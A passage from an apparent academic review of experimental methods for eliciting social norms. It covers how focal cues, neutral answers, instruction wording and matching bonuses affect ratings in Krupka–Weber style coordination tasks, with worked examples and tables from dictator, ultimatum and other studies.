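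Enlarging the smile added nothing to the effect of the plain faces, though it made the smile much more noticeable. Other experiments suggest that having an odd one out is not always enough for players to match. Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024), in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, found that players readily settled on an option that differed in kind from the rest when none of the options was prominent, but not when some were. A label that expresses a familiar norm may be prominent enough to make players less likely to settle on the odd one out, although neither experiment tested this.

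The results for generous gifts are a weaker test than they may seem, because "very appropriate" was already the most common answer for every gift above $5 when respondents saw only labels. The smile increased that answer's lead. For an $8 gift, this raised the share of respondents who would have won the bonus from 38 to 54 percent. The experiment does not show whether a cue could have overturned a narrow majority for a different answer.

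Fallucchi and Nosenzo added a second series of experiments in the version they published in 2021, bringing the total to more than 3,000 participants. They concluded that the method is robust, "especially when there are clear normative expectations". This is a more favourable summary than in the 2020 paper, which warned that the method is more vulnerable where consensus is weak. The 2020 paper also suggested that researchers who are unsure whether a situation has a clear norm could repeat the task with faces on the scale, and should distrust the ratings if they change substantially.

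### Legal limits as a rival cue

In many situations that interest researchers, the law is the most obvious alternative to the norm for respondents trying to match each other's ratings. Lane and colleagues met this problem when they studied whether laws change norms. Their respondents in the United Kingdom read short stories about acts just inside or just outside a legal limit, such as a shopkeeper selling alcohol to a customer one month over or one month under 18. The two sales are nearly identical apart from their legality, so a sudden fall in the ratings at the limit suggests that the law has affected the norm. But respondents could produce the same fall by rating everything legal "appropriate" and everything illegal "inappropriate" because they expect others to do so.

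The researchers tried to discourage this by stating in the instructions that an act can be appropriate without being legal, and the first stories included someone driving slowly and safely without a seat belt. They also compared the rating task with the two-step method, in which respondents have no partners to coordinate with. If the fall came from matching on legality, it should have been smaller with that method. For the sale of alcohol, the average dropped by 0.86 in a 2019 sample that did the rating task and by 1.10 in a 2021 sample that guessed other people's opinions. The samples came from different companies and years, so little can be concluded from the difference between the two figures, but the comparison provides no evidence that matching inflated the fall. The law's effect also varied between situations, which it would not have done if people had simply matched on legality. Among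 students, the rating for driving on a motorway fell by only 0.27 between 69 and 71 mph, on either side of the 70 mph limit.

In another experiment with 1,554 people, Lane and colleagues added an invented limit to each of five stories. The driver, for example, remembers a petition to raise the speed limit to 75 mph on the grounds that driving is appropriate up to that speed and inappropriate above it. Respondents could have used the invented limit to match their ratings to other people's. Among the 653 people who did the rating task, it had a marginally significant effect in only one story, about carrying undeclared cash through customs. In that story, the average rating fell by 0.22 at the invented limit, compared with 0.88 at the legal limit.

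Only the invented limit for drinking and driving had as much effect as the real one, and only among people using the two-step method. Those respondents earned nothing by matching each other, so a search for a focal point can't explain the result. A panel of scientists recommended the limit in that story, and respondents may have expected others to take the advice seriously.

A petition is a weaker test than the law, because respondents have less reason to expect strangers to follow it. The invented limits show that respondents don't base their answers on a rule just because the story states it. The similar results from the two methods are stronger evidence against matching on legality. Lane and colleagues covered 7,000 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and China in the version published in 2023, and reported that their findings held across methods of measuring norms.

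### An answer in the middle

Krupka and Weber left out a neutral category to guard against easy matching. As a result, respondents who think an action is neither right nor wrong have to rate it as one or the other, and the profile may then show a norm where none exists.

Bogliacino, Aycinena and Kimbrough (2024), in *Eliciting normative expectations with coordination games allowing for neutral report*, used dictator games and everyday stories to test a five-answer scale that included "neither socially appropriate nor inappropriate". They found no evidence that the middle answer distorted the ratings, and little change in the distribution of answers. Some people might have chosen it because they had no idea, so the researchers also added an "I don't know" answer, with payments that made it worth choosing for anyone unsure. The results for the neutral answer still held, which suggests that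 respondents who chose it meant it literally.

They also report that the task's results were robust to competing focal points and did not show norms where none applied. In 2024 they advised using the neutral answer only where some actions may fall under no norm, or where people may judge departures from the best action differently depending on their direction, as they do in the dictator game. A later version, *Measuring Norms*, is more favourable to the neutral answer because it slightly improved predictions of what dictators do. Krupka and Weber's precaution therefore seems to have been unnecessary, at least in the situations tested.

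### Which premises the tests support

The experiments with faces, invented limits and a middle answer give good reason to think that no other cue stands out more than the norm when people rate dictators who keep more than half or split the money equally. Fallucchi, Fromell and Nosenzo (2026), in *Incentivizing social norm elicitation*, also found no distortion from other cues in a different set of stories. The faces did move the ratings of dictators who give away most of the money, so researchers should not treat small differences between those average ratings as differences in norms.

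The tests provide less evidence about whether the group shares a judgement in the first place. Fallucchi and Nosenzo classed actions as having a clear norm because respondents in earlier rating tasks had largely agreed about them. They therefore found that ratings are hard to disturb where respondents already agree, but a strong cue in the original task could also have produced that agreement. The list of actions itself may be such a cue. The equal split stands out as the midpoint of the eleven rows, and respondents could match one another fairly well by giving it the top rating and lowering their ratings with each additional dollar the dictator keeps. All three groups in the experiment with faces rated the same actions, so comparing them cannot show how much this pattern helped respondents match.

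It is also unclear why respondents ignored the smile when they rated small gifts. They may have expected everyone else to rely on the norm, as the last of the five premises requires. Or they may not have been trying to match others' ratings, and just gave their own opinion of a dictator who gives nothing. Both explanations predict the same ratings wherever personal opinion and the norm agree, and the main experiment had no group without the bonus for comparison.

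## Whether respondents give their own opinion or predict others'

Krupka and Weber's instructions give respondents reasons both to state their own opinions and to predict other people's. Krupka and Weber tell respondents to answer truthfully, according to their own opinions of what is socially appropriate, and ask in the tables whether they "believe" an action is appropriate. But the bonus goes to those who tick the most common answer. Krupka and Weber wanted the bonus to have more influence than the wording, and write that it gives respondents a reason "not to reveal their own personal preferences" but to match other people's answers.

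### The conflict in the wording

König-Kersting gives the example of a rich respondent who thinks that a dictator should keep only $3, but is sure that most people favour an equal split. Suppose she would call the equal split only "somewhat appropriate", because the dictator could afford to give more. She thinks there is an 80 percent chance that "very appropriate" will be the most common answer and a 10 percent chance that her own answer will be, so answering honestly lowers her chance of matching by 70 percentage points. König-Kersting's experiments offered a $0.75 bonus that depended on one of eleven ratings, so honesty would cost her about 5 cents on average. She might well give up that much to follow the written instructions.

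The instructions narrow this conflict by defining socially appropriate behaviour as what most people agree is correct or ethical. If the rich respondent applies that definition, her honest answer is "very appropriate" and she gives up nothing by reporting it. The conflict remains for anyone who reads the request for an opinion as asking for their own view.

Charness and colleagues note that the wording nudges respondents towards an answer that stands out in a "normative sense". This is a good reason to mention social appropriateness, but not to ask for the respondent's own opinion, because a question about what most people consider appropriate would point to the norm just as clearly.

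Giving one's own opinion and predicting others' answers can produce different averages even when everyone knows what others think. For example, 100 people might rate a dictator who keeps $8, with 60 privately considering this somewhat inappropriate and 40 very inappropriate. If they all give their own opinions, the average is −0.60. If they all know how opinion is divided and try to match the most common answer, everyone chooses "somewhat inappropriate" and the average is −0.33. Accurate predictions should therefore agree with each other more than opinions do.

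People can predict others' ratings when the instructions make clear whom to match. In *When in Rome*, Krupka, Weber and colleagues (2022) had students born inside and outside the United States rate behaviour involving tipping and punctuality, where norms differ between countries. Foreign-born students gave different ratings when they had to match students in the United States than when they had to match people from their home country. They would have had no reason to change their answers if they were just reporting their own opinions. But those instructions drew attention to a particular group, whereas in the usual task respondents rate an anonymous dictator's choices and the instructions mention only the other people in the session.

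### Six versions of the task

König-Kersting tested whether the conflict affects the ratings by varying the question, the bonus and the reminders. The 1,228 participants, all US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, rated the eleven choices in the give version. Four groups could earn the bonus. Three of them saw the original question about their own belief; one was reminded of the bonus at the first rating, one at every rating and one never. The fourth group had to say what most people think, which removed the conflict. Two more groups earned only a fixed payment. One gave their own beliefs, and the other guessed what most people believe.

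After the ratings, participants had to recall whether their task had been to give their own belief or most people's, and what their payment had depended on. So many answered wrongly that König-Kersting repeated the experiment with new participants, who had to answer both questions correctly before they could start. The table shows the percentage who recalled each point correctly afterwards, in the first experiment and then in the second. Each group had about 100 people in each experiment.

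| Question | Bonus | Recalled the task | Recalled the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own belief | Yes, one reminder | 47, then 62 | 53, then 70 |
| Own belief | Yes, constant reminders | 52, then 62 | 44, then 62 |
| Own belief | Yes, no reminders | 51, then 68 | 44, then 69 |
| Most people's belief | Yes | 63, then 79 | 38, then 71 |
| Own belief | No | 50, then 68 | 44, then 74 |
| Most people's belief | No | 51, then 76 | 41, then 69 |
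| All groups | | 52, then 69 | 44, then 69 |

The figures for the first experiment are close to what guessing would produce. A random guess would be right half the time on the question about the task, which had two possible answers, and a third of the time on the question about payment, which had three. If everyone who did not remember guessed at random, only about 5 percent remembered the task and about 16 percent remembered the payment. In the second experiment, the same calculation gives 38 percent for the task and 54 percent for the payment.

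The wording conflict may explain some of the wrong answers. The question asked for a personal belief, but a participant who realized that only matching others' answers earned the bonus could reasonably say that the task was to judge what most people believe. The two groups without a bonus did not face this conflict, yet in the first experiment they too were right only about half the time. Many participants seem to have given little attention to the instructions.

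The ratings barely differed between the two experiments, and they didn't vary systematically with the number of reminders. They also didn't differ systematically between participants who had the original wording and bonus and those who had no bonus and stated either their own beliefs or most people's. The next table compares some of the averages, pooled across both experiments, to Krupka and Weber's.

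| Question and bonus | Give $0 | Give $2 | Give $5 | Give $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own belief, bonus, one reminder | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Most people's belief, bonus | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Own belief, no bonus | −0.08 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Most people's belief, no bonus | −0.11 | 0.08 | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| Krupka and Weber | −0.80 | −0.44 | 0.87 | 0.18 |

One group in the first experiment did differ. Participants who could earn a bonus for saying what most people think gave an average rating of 0.23 to a dictator who gives nothing, compared with −0.13 under the original wording. König-Kersting reports significant differences for gifts of up to $3, though the tables show them only for $0, $1 and $2. It would be surprising if people really thought that most others approve of giving nothing. Inattention is a more likely cause than the new wording, because this group also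 had the lowest share of participants who could recall how the payment worked, and the difference did not appear again in the second experiment.

König-Kersting adds that the difference disappears among participants who recalled the payment correctly. The difference for giving nothing shrank from 0.36 to 0.18, but only 42 and 54 people remained in the two groups, so the comparison could easily miss a real effect.

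### How much the unchanged ratings can show

König-Kersting concluded that the conflict "is of no consequence", but these participants' ratings did not show much of a norm. With the original wording, about half of them rated keeping all $10 as appropriate to some degree, compared with 8 percent of Krupka and Weber's respondents.

The scale cannot explain this contrast. The published article quotes the original question with its four answers, but the tables in the 2021 version by König-Kersting show that participants chose among six. With either four or six answers, respondents have to choose a side of the middle. Showing the actions in random order may have reduced the differences between ratings, but it would be odd if half the participants needed to see the other options before they could object to a dictator who gives nothing. Among those who recalled the payment correctly, 57 percent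 called giving nothing inappropriate, far below Krupka and Weber's 92 percent.

Inattentive answers make real differences harder to find. Based on the published distributions, a comparison of two groups of about 200 people had roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 in the rating of giving nothing, which is about the size of Krupka and Weber's differences between giving and taking. But if half the people in each group answered without regard to the question, a true difference of 0.2 among the others would appear as only 0.1 in the full sample, and the chance of detecting it would fall to about 30 percent. The data therefore make large effects of the wording unlikely, at least for respondents like these, but provide little evidence about moderate effects among people who read the instructions.

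The ratings also show no sign that the bonus helped participants predict one another. If participants had known what others thought and used it, those who earned money for matching should have agreed more closely than those who gave their own beliefs. On average, 30 percent of participants with the original wording and bonus chose the most common rating of an action, compared with 29 percent of those who gave their own beliefs without a bonus. Participants may have ignored the bonus, or tried to match without knowing what others would tick. They may also have assumed that other people shared their views, a tendency psychologists call the false consensus effect, in which case both questions would have led them to the same answer.

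König-Kersting became more cautious between the two versions of the paper. The 2021 version listed task understanding among the things that do not affect the method's results, and suggested that asking for people's beliefs might be "a viable alternative". The 2024 version says it would be premature to conclude that understanding does not matter. In the dictator game, personal beliefs and the norm are probably close together, so people who misunderstand the task may still give similar ratings to those who understand it. König-Kersting cites other situations in which personal beliefs differ from the norm, where a misunderstanding could change the result.

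### Five methods and two versions of the game

Huffman and colleagues had a better chance of finding differences between methods because their respondents' ratings varied much more from choice to choice. They also used both the give and take versions of the game, so they could check whether each method detected a difference between the versions that earlier respondents had clearly recognised.

Huffman and colleagues assigned 751 Americans to five methods, about 150 to each, and each person rated only one version of the game. One group, the evaluators, answered Krupka and Weber's question with no bonus and nobody to match. Two groups guessed the evaluators' most common ratings, one with a $2 bonus and one without, which is a form of the two-step method. A fourth group did the original rating task with a $2 bonus. The fifth guessed the most common rating in the study, with no bonus. The researchers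 treat this as an unpaid version of the rating task, but its wording also differs from the paid version's because it asks outright for a guess.

People rated taking more harshly than not giving under all five methods, so Krupka and Weber's main contrast does not depend on the bonus or on the conflicting instructions. In the original task, only three of the 22 sets of ratings differed significantly from the 2013 ratings.

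The size of the contrast varied. The table gives the average rating of the five choices that leave the dictator with $6 to $10, calculated from the published estimates. The gap is the difference between the two versions' average ratings.

| Method | Give version | Take version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question, no bonus (evaluators) | −0.25 | −0.68 | 0.43 |
| Guess the evaluators' ratings, bonus | −0.28 | −0.64 | 0.36 |
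| Guess the evaluators' ratings, no bonus | −0.41 | −0.68 | 0.27 |
| Rating task, bonus | −0.42 | −0.64 | 0.22 |
| Guess the study's most common rating, no bonus | −0.40 | −0.57 | 0.17 |

The gap in Krupka and Weber's own data, calculated in the same way, is 0.19. Only the evaluators' gap differs significantly from the gap in the paid rating task. The estimated difference is 0.21, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.39, so the evaluators may have seen a much greater contrast between giving and taking than people who did the rating task, or only a slightly greater one.

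These figures are the best evidence so far on whether respondents predict others' ratings. The evaluators and the people in the paid rating task answered the same question, so their ratings should have been similar if the bonus group had ignored the bonus and given their own beliefs. The ratings were similar in the take version, but in the give version the bonus group was significantly harsher, averaging −0.42 against the evaluators' −0.25. That is much closer to the −0.40 from people who had to guess the most common rating, so at least some of the bonus group were probably trying to predict.

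We can be less sure that respondents in Krupka and Weber's original sessions did the same, because those sessions had no check of understanding. Huffman and colleagues checked everyone's understanding before the ratings began, and anyone in the paid task who planned to report a personal belief learned that this was wrong and had to choose again. Krupka and Weber's average for the give version was −0.38, which is also closer to the predictions than to the evaluators' ratings, but it came from different people more than a decade earlier.

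### What the comprehension check measured

The check was one multiple-choice question about how to respond. Nearly half of the people in the study's two groups that had to match others failed it on their first attempt, compared with fewer than 10 percent of the evaluators. Huffman and colleagues take this as a sign that the rating task is confusing.

The comparison exaggerates the difference because the evaluators had an easier question. They chose between reporting their personal beliefs, which was correct, and an obviously wrong answer. Everyone else also saw a third option, about reporting the most common rating, which was correct for them. This left "personal beliefs" as a plausible wrong answer, which the evaluators didn't have. In the paid rating task, choosing it was hardly a mistake, since the instructions had just asked respondents what they believed.

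The people who guessed the evaluators' ratings are a fairer comparison, because they also had three options. They averaged 0.16 wrong answers each with a bonus and 0.24 without, compared with 0.39 in the paid rating task and 0.55 in the unpaid one. The rating task therefore seems harder to understand than the two-step method.

The wording conflict cannot be the main reason for the wrong answers, because the group with the most of them had clear instructions to guess the most common rating and was not asked for a personal belief. The bonus may even have helped people understand, because people in the bonus groups were asked in the check how to respond to earn $2, a hint that they might need to give something other than a personal belief.

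### Why the rating task showed a smaller gap

Huffman and colleagues suggest two reasons why the rating task might understate the contrast between giving and taking. Respondents may be confused about what to report, or they may not know what others will tick (strategic uncertainty). Someone who is unsure whether others will react to the word "take" might base their ratings on the final amounts, which are the same in both versions. The researchers conclude that strategic uncertainty is largely responsible.

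They argue against confusion partly because attempts to reduce it have not changed the ratings much. Their own respondents had to pass the check before continuing, and the average ratings were still close to the original ones. König-Kersting's mandatory questions made no difference either, but those experiments used only the give version, so they could not have shown a change in the gap. A confused respondent can also pass the check by elimination, because it has three options and allows unlimited attempts.

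The group that guessed the study's most common rating without a bonus is a better test of the wording. If the conflict between the question and the bonus had been hiding part of the gap, removing that conflict should have widened it. The gap was 0.17, no wider than the 0.22 in the paid task. The conflicting instructions therefore probably don't explain the smaller gap, although other kinds of confusion could.

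One can test for strategic uncertainty by comparing the rating task with the two-step method, which avoids guesses about guesses. The gap was wider with the two-step method, by 0.14 with a bonus and 0.10 without one. Neither increase is statistically significant alone, though by a rough calculation the two combined are close to the usual threshold. This fits the researchers' explanation, but people also understood the two-step method better, so less confusion could have widened the gap. Huffman and colleagues did not ask respondents how sure they were of other people's answers, which would have helped separate the two explanations.

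The averages for each version of the game also rule out one form of the explanation, that respondents drifted towards the middle of the scale. Huffman and colleagues cite research in which people who are unsure of their best choice drift towards an intermediate one. If respondents had done this, the rating task would have produced milder averages than the evaluators' in both versions. Its averages were instead harsher in the give version and almost the same in the take version. Nearly all of the evaluators' wider gap comes from their more lenient view of dictators who give little.

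Respondents who fell back on the final amounts could still produce this pattern, but only if they gave ratings nearly as harsh as those for taking. People may also expect others to judge a stingy dictator more severely than they do themselves. The smaller gap in the rating task would then reflect a real difference between the two kinds of belief, not an error. The guesses about the evaluators do not show which explanation is right. With a bonus, people guessed the evaluators' lenient view of the give version almost exactly (−0.28), but without one they guessed −0.41.

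### A direct question about society

The evaluators' answers, like the other ratings, are about perceived norms. The evaluators had to say how *socially* appropriate each choice was, and the definition they read referred to what most people agree on. An evaluator who saw nothing wrong with keeping $8, but knew that most people disapprove, should have called it inappropriate. Huffman and colleagues likewise describe the answers as beliefs about what society considers appropriate, which may reflect personal opinions "to some extent".

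König-Kersting's question about personal belief has the same limitation, because it was also about social appropriateness. Neither study therefore compares the rating task with what people themselves think is right, regardless of others' opinions. To do that, researchers would have to leave the word "social" and its definition out of the question and ask, for example, whether the respondent personally thinks it is wrong to keep $8.

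The direct question has some appeal as a replacement for the rating task because it is cheaper and easier to understand. The evaluators' ratings also fitted real dictators' choices slightly better than the other ratings did. But Huffman and colleagues advise caution where norms are controversial. Respondents there are more likely to disagree with the majority, and without a bonus they have no financial reason to set their own views aside or to resist giving the answer that makes them look good. Fallucchi and colleagues tested the effect of the bonus separately, with more than 5,000 participants.

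## What payment changes

A matching bonus costs money and makes the instructions longer, so researchers need some reason to think that it improves the ratings.

### Reasons for and against a bonus

People may read more carefully when they can earn a bonus for their answers. The bonus may also help them understand the task, because the rule for earning it makes clear that they should match other people's ratings rather than give their own opinion.

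Payment may matter most when respondents would prefer a particular norm. A dictator who has just kept $8 might prefer to say that most people approve of that choice. If she knows that most people disapprove, saying otherwise loses her a chance to earn money only when there is a bonus.

The main objection to payment is that it could distort the ratings. It gives people a reason to match each other's ratings using any cue that stands out, even one unrelated to the norm. It might also make them think about money and so judge the pursuit of profit more kindly. Some psychologists have found that reminders of money make people more materialistic, but other researchers could not replicate all of these results.

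### Ultimatum offers and political opinions

Veselý (2015), in *Elicitation of normative and fairness judgments*, compared paid and unpaid ratings of the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and neither player gets anything if the other rejects the proposal. The raters were 270 university students who did not play the game. Veselý told all of them to give the rating they thought would be most common in the session, so the two groups differed only in payment. Raters in the paid group earned about $3.50 if one randomly drawn rating matched the most common one.

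The table shows the average ratings of appropriateness, converted from Veselý's four-point scoring to the scale from −1 to 1.

| Offer out of $10 | Bonus | No bonus |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | −0.94 | −0.94 |
| $1 | −0.72 | −0.81 |
| $2 | −0.48 | −0.62 |
| $3 | −0.12 | −0.23 |
| $4 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| $5 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| $6 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| $7 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| $8 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| $9 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| $10 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

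Veselý concluded that people give virtually the same answers with and without a bonus. This holds for most offers, but the paid group was somewhat more lenient about offers of $1 to $3. The difference of 0.14 at $2 would be statistically significant on its own, by a rough calculation from the published standard errors, but it is less surprising given that it is the largest of eleven differences.

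Veselý's main test could easily have missed such a difference. It fitted one straight line to each student's ratings of offers from $0 to $5 and another to those from $5 to $10, then compared the two groups' slopes. Both groups gave the same average ratings at $0 and $5, so their slopes over that range were almost equal even though their ratings in between differed. A second test compared each group's average rating across all offers, where close agreement about the other offers made the difference small.

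Veselý also suggested why a bonus might have little effect. Anyone can see that offering nothing is inappropriate, so respondents don't need a bonus to say so. Other ratings may be too hard for motivation to help. For example, a bonus won't help a student who knows that an offer is inappropriate but can't tell whether others would call it "somewhat" or "very" inappropriate.

Groenendyk, Kimbrough and Pickup (2022), in *How Norms Shape the Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, applied the method to political norms. They asked Americans who called themselves liberals or conservatives to rate, from 0 to 10, how much others in their camp would approve of their voting for a candidate with a certain position on each of 16 issues, such as abortion or defence spending. 467 respondents could earn $2 by matching the most common answer on one randomly drawn issue, while 494 others were offered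 no bonus.

Payment changed average expected approval only slightly, but it often reduced the spread of answers, mainly on issues where respondents expected very strong approval or disapproval. This suggests that payment helped most where people already knew the norm and only had to report it carefully. It helped much less where the norm was unclear, which is where researchers most need help.

### A beggar, a drug company and a lost wallet

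Fallucchi and colleagues tested several possible effects of payment in three online studies with 5,114 people in the United Kingdom. In the first, 1,105 participants rated the behaviour in three short stories. All were asked to match the most common rating, but only about half were offered a bonus of £1 for each match. This group could earn up to £3 for about five minutes' work, so the bonus was large enough to notice.

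It still made little difference to the quality of the answers.

| Measure | No bonus | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Understood that the task was to match others | 57% | 60% |
| Remembered the time on a clock in the last story | 46% | 50% |
| Average time taken | 305 seconds | 320 seconds |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The paid group's instructions were also 104 words longer, so reading them could account for the extra 15 seconds. For the last story, the researchers reversed the order of the answers without warning, to catch people who were ticking boxes by position, and again found no significant difference in the ratings. Payment did seem to keep people from quitting, as eight participants dropped out of the paid group and 30 dropped out of the unpaid group.

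In one story, a doctor ignores a beggar after reading an article, planted as a cue, that calls doing so "very socially appropriate". If payment makes people look for something to match on, the paid group should have followed the article more often. The average rating was 0.29 with a bonus and 0.28 without, so payment made the cue little or no more attractive. But everyone read the same story, so the comparison can't show whether the article influenced both groups equally.

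Another story, in which a drug company raises the price of a medicine after demand grows, tested for a money-minded outlook. The researchers expected the paid group to be more forgiving, but its ratings were harsher, averaging −0.87 against −0.79 in the other group. They had planned to test only for a shift towards approval, so they counted this as no effect. But the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.09 to 0.33 standard deviations, so payment probably did make these ratings harsher, whereas critics had feared it would make them more lenient.

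The bonus probably lowered the average rating by reducing careless answers. When almost everyone chooses the lowest rating, a mistaken answer can only raise the average. The paid group's ratings were also less spread out, with a standard deviation of 0.33 compared with 0.41. Groenendyk and colleagues found a similar pattern for the clearest political norms.

### Rating a rule that helps or hurts the rater

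The participants in these comparisons had nothing to gain from one norm rather than another. In their second study, Fallucchi and colleagues gave 2,512 people a personal stake. Participants copied ten strings of letters and numbers, some of them hard to read because characters such as "I" and "l" looked alike. Each then learned that they had done better or worse than another person. For nearly all participants, the researchers chose at random whether to compare them with someone who had a lower or a higher score.

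Participants then rated how appropriate it would be to give a 50p bonus to whoever had done better. They had to match the most common rating, and in the paid version a match earned £1. Chance had decided who was ahead, so those ahead and those behind should on average have had the same idea of the norm. If those behind rated the rule as less appropriate, it was probably because it would cost them money. Fallucchi and colleagues call this "moral hypocrisy".

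The data were collected in three waves. The effect size in the table is the difference between the two groups in standard deviations. A negative value means that those who were behind gave the rule lower ratings.

| Wave | Bonus for matching | People | Average, ahead | Average, behind | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 484 | 0.680 | 0.671 | −0.02 (−0.20 to 0.16) |
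| 2 | No | 1,020 | 0.717 | 0.605 | −0.23 (−0.35 to −0.10) |
| 1 and 2 | No | 1,504 | 0.705 | 0.626 | −0.17 (−0.27 to −0.06) |
| 3 | Yes | 1,008 | 0.667 | 0.674 | 0.02 (−0.11 to 0.14) |

Without a bonus, people tended to rate the rule higher if it favoured them. With a bonus, this gap in ratings disappeared. Two gaps can differ by chance even when only one is significant, so Fallucchi and colleagues tested the difference between them directly. Payment reduced the gap by an estimated 0.086 points on the scale from −1 to 1 (standard error 0.039), which is significant at the 5 percent level.

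This is the best evidence that payment improves the ratings, but the paid and unpaid participants came from separate waves, so they were not randomly assigned to payment. The gap also varied between the two unpaid waves, from 0.009 points in the first to 0.112 in the second. That difference of about 0.10 is slightly larger than the estimated effect of the bonus. If the researchers had compared only the first unpaid wave with the paid one, they would have found almost no effect. Combining the unpaid waves, as they did, gives a fairer estimate than choosing either one, but randomly assigning people to all four conditions would give more convincing evidence.

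The study also doesn't establish that payment removes the whole bias, because the interval for the paid wave still allows for a self-serving gap of about a tenth of a standard deviation. The bias was small even without payment. Both groups considered the rule appropriate, and the unpaid gap of 0.08 is less than half the typical difference between the give and take versions of the dictator game.

Payment had a clearer effect on understanding here than in the first study. Seventy-two percent of paid participants knew that they had to match others' ratings, compared with 61 percent of unpaid participants. The money itself may not be the reason, since explaining the bonus for matching also repeats the task. Participants who misunderstood the task learned the correct answer before they rated the rule.

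Fallucchi and colleagues cite *Self-serving Bias in Redistribution Choices* (Amasino, Pace and van der Weele, 2023), which found that people gave self-serving answers when asked for their personal opinions about redistributing money, but not in the paid rating task. Payment was not the only difference between the two questions, however, because the first was about the respondent's own view and the second was about the norm.

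In *Variations in the Two-Step Norm Elicitation Procedure*, Plaß varied only the payment. Participants first chose how to divide £2.50 as dictators. They then gave their own opinion of sharing the money equally or almost equally, and guessed which opinion was most common. The most common opinion was "very appropriate". With a 25p bonus for a correct guess, 41 percent guessed this, compared with 28 percent without the bonus. The difference is significant in Plaß's one-sided test, but would narrowly miss the usual threshold in a two-sided test.

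The unpaid participants mostly erred by underestimating how strongly others approved of fair sharing. About a quarter of them had just decided to give 50p or less, and may have wanted to believe that others would not mind. Careless guessing could also have produced this pattern.

### A photograph of the researcher

Respondents may also say what they think the researcher wants to hear. In their third study, Fallucchi and colleagues asked 1,497 men to match other men's ratings of behaviour in stories about matters such as sexism at work and fathers as breadwinners, with no chance of a bonus. A separate group of men had confirmed that they expected women to judge the behaviour more harshly than men do. Some participants saw a photograph of a male researcher on the screen, and others saw a photograph of a female researcher.

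The researcher's sex had no detectable effect; the average across the stories was 0.03 standard deviations. Fallucchi and colleagues did not run a paid version because they had found no bias to correct, so this study can't show whether payment protects against such a bias. A photograph also puts less pressure on people than a researcher sitting in the same room.

### Why agreement does not make the ratings valid

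Agreement between paid and unpaid ratings shows only that the bonus did not change the answers. Both groups can still be wrong about the norm in the same way. They may share a mistaken belief about what others think, or assume that everyone agrees with them and report their own opinions. They may also follow the same cue, such as the equal split's place in the middle of the list. Unpaid respondents might rate the equal split highest because that looks sensible, and paid ones because they expect others to do so. The two sets of ratings could then be identical even if the group had no norm.

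In König-Kersting's experiments, for instance, paid and unpaid ratings agreed even though many respondents seem to have paid little attention to the task.

Disagreement between paid and unpaid ratings is also hard to interpret without an independent standard. Nobody knows whether −0.87 or −0.79 is closer to the real norm about the drug company's price rise. The study with the copying task is more informative because chance decided who was ahead. The norm could not depend on that, so any gap between the two groups' ratings had to be an error. But the absence of a gap between the paid groups shows only that self-interest did not make their ratings differ. Both groups could still have overestimated how much others approved of the rule by the same amount.

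### When to pay

An unpaid questionnaire is usually good enough when respondents have no stake in the answer and the researcher mainly wants to know which actions people consider better or worse. In the study with three stories, bonuses came to as much as £3 a person, five times the fee for taking part, and that money could have paid for a larger sample. Payment is more useful for measuring small differences between averages, since the results for low ultimatum offers and the drug company suggest that it can shift ratings by about 0.1. Veselý recommended collecting some ratings with payment and some without, which would show whether payment matters in a new setting. This check is useful because, as Charness and colleagues point out, most tests of the method have used the dictator game, where norms seem to be strong.

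Paying a bonus does not remove the need to check that respondents understand the task. In the first two studies by Fallucchi and colleagues, 28 to 40 percent of participants did not realise that they had to match other people's ratings, even though a bonus was offered. The researchers recommend asking a control question and considering whether to exclude those who fail it. Excluding that many people could leave an unusually attentive sample, so the results are worth reporting both with and without them.

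Payment matters more when respondents rate actions they have just chosen themselves, or rules that will affect their own earnings. In these cases, Fallucchi and colleagues recommend a bonus and advise against the two-step method, because respondents give their personal opinions without payment in the first step and can skew them in their own favour.

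## Perceived approval and private conviction

A respondent who understands the rating task, wants the bonus and ignores every distracting cue can still choose an answer she disagrees with. Even if researchers removed the conflict between the question and the bonus, the ratings would show what people think others approve of, which may differ from what they approve of themselves.

### One hundred people who misjudge each other

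In a hypothetical group of 100 people rating a dictator who keeps $7 of the $10, 70 privately find this choice acceptable and 30 do not. But 80 believe that most of the others condemn it. At least 50 people must therefore accept the choice while believing that most others condemn it.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that everyone uses only the two middle answers and rates the action as they think most others see it. Then 80 people tick "somewhat inappropriate" and 20 tick "somewhat appropriate". The modal answer is "somewhat inappropriate", and the average is

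(0.8 × −1/3) + (0.2 × 1/3) = −0.20.

If the same people had given their private opinions, the average would have been

(0.7 × 1/3) + (0.3 × −1/3) ≈ 0.13.

The task worked as intended, but the profile shows disapproval of a choice that most of the group accepts. Krupka and Weber's average for keeping $7 in the give version was −0.16, close to the invented figure. Their ratings alone can't show how many respondents personally disapproved and how many only expected others to.

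The bonus doesn't correct the mistake, because only the 80 people who are wrong about the others' opinions match the modal answer and can win the money. A larger bonus would just give the 20 who judged the others correctly a stronger reason to find out what the rest will tick and copy it.

This is another case of pluralistic ignorance. It can last a long time, because people who expect disapproval keep their views to themselves, so nobody learns how common those views are. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) mentions a related case from 1968, when most white Americans greatly overestimated how many other whites supported racial segregation.

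### Saudi husbands and women's work

Bursztyn and colleagues studied what married men in Saudi Arabia thought about women's employment. They brought 500 men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel in Riyadh, in sessions of about 30. The men in each session came from the same part of the city, and on average each knew about half of the others. The men answered anonymously on their phones whether they agreed that "women should be allowed to work outside the home". Then they guessed how many of the others in the session had agreed, and the closest guess won a $20 gift card.

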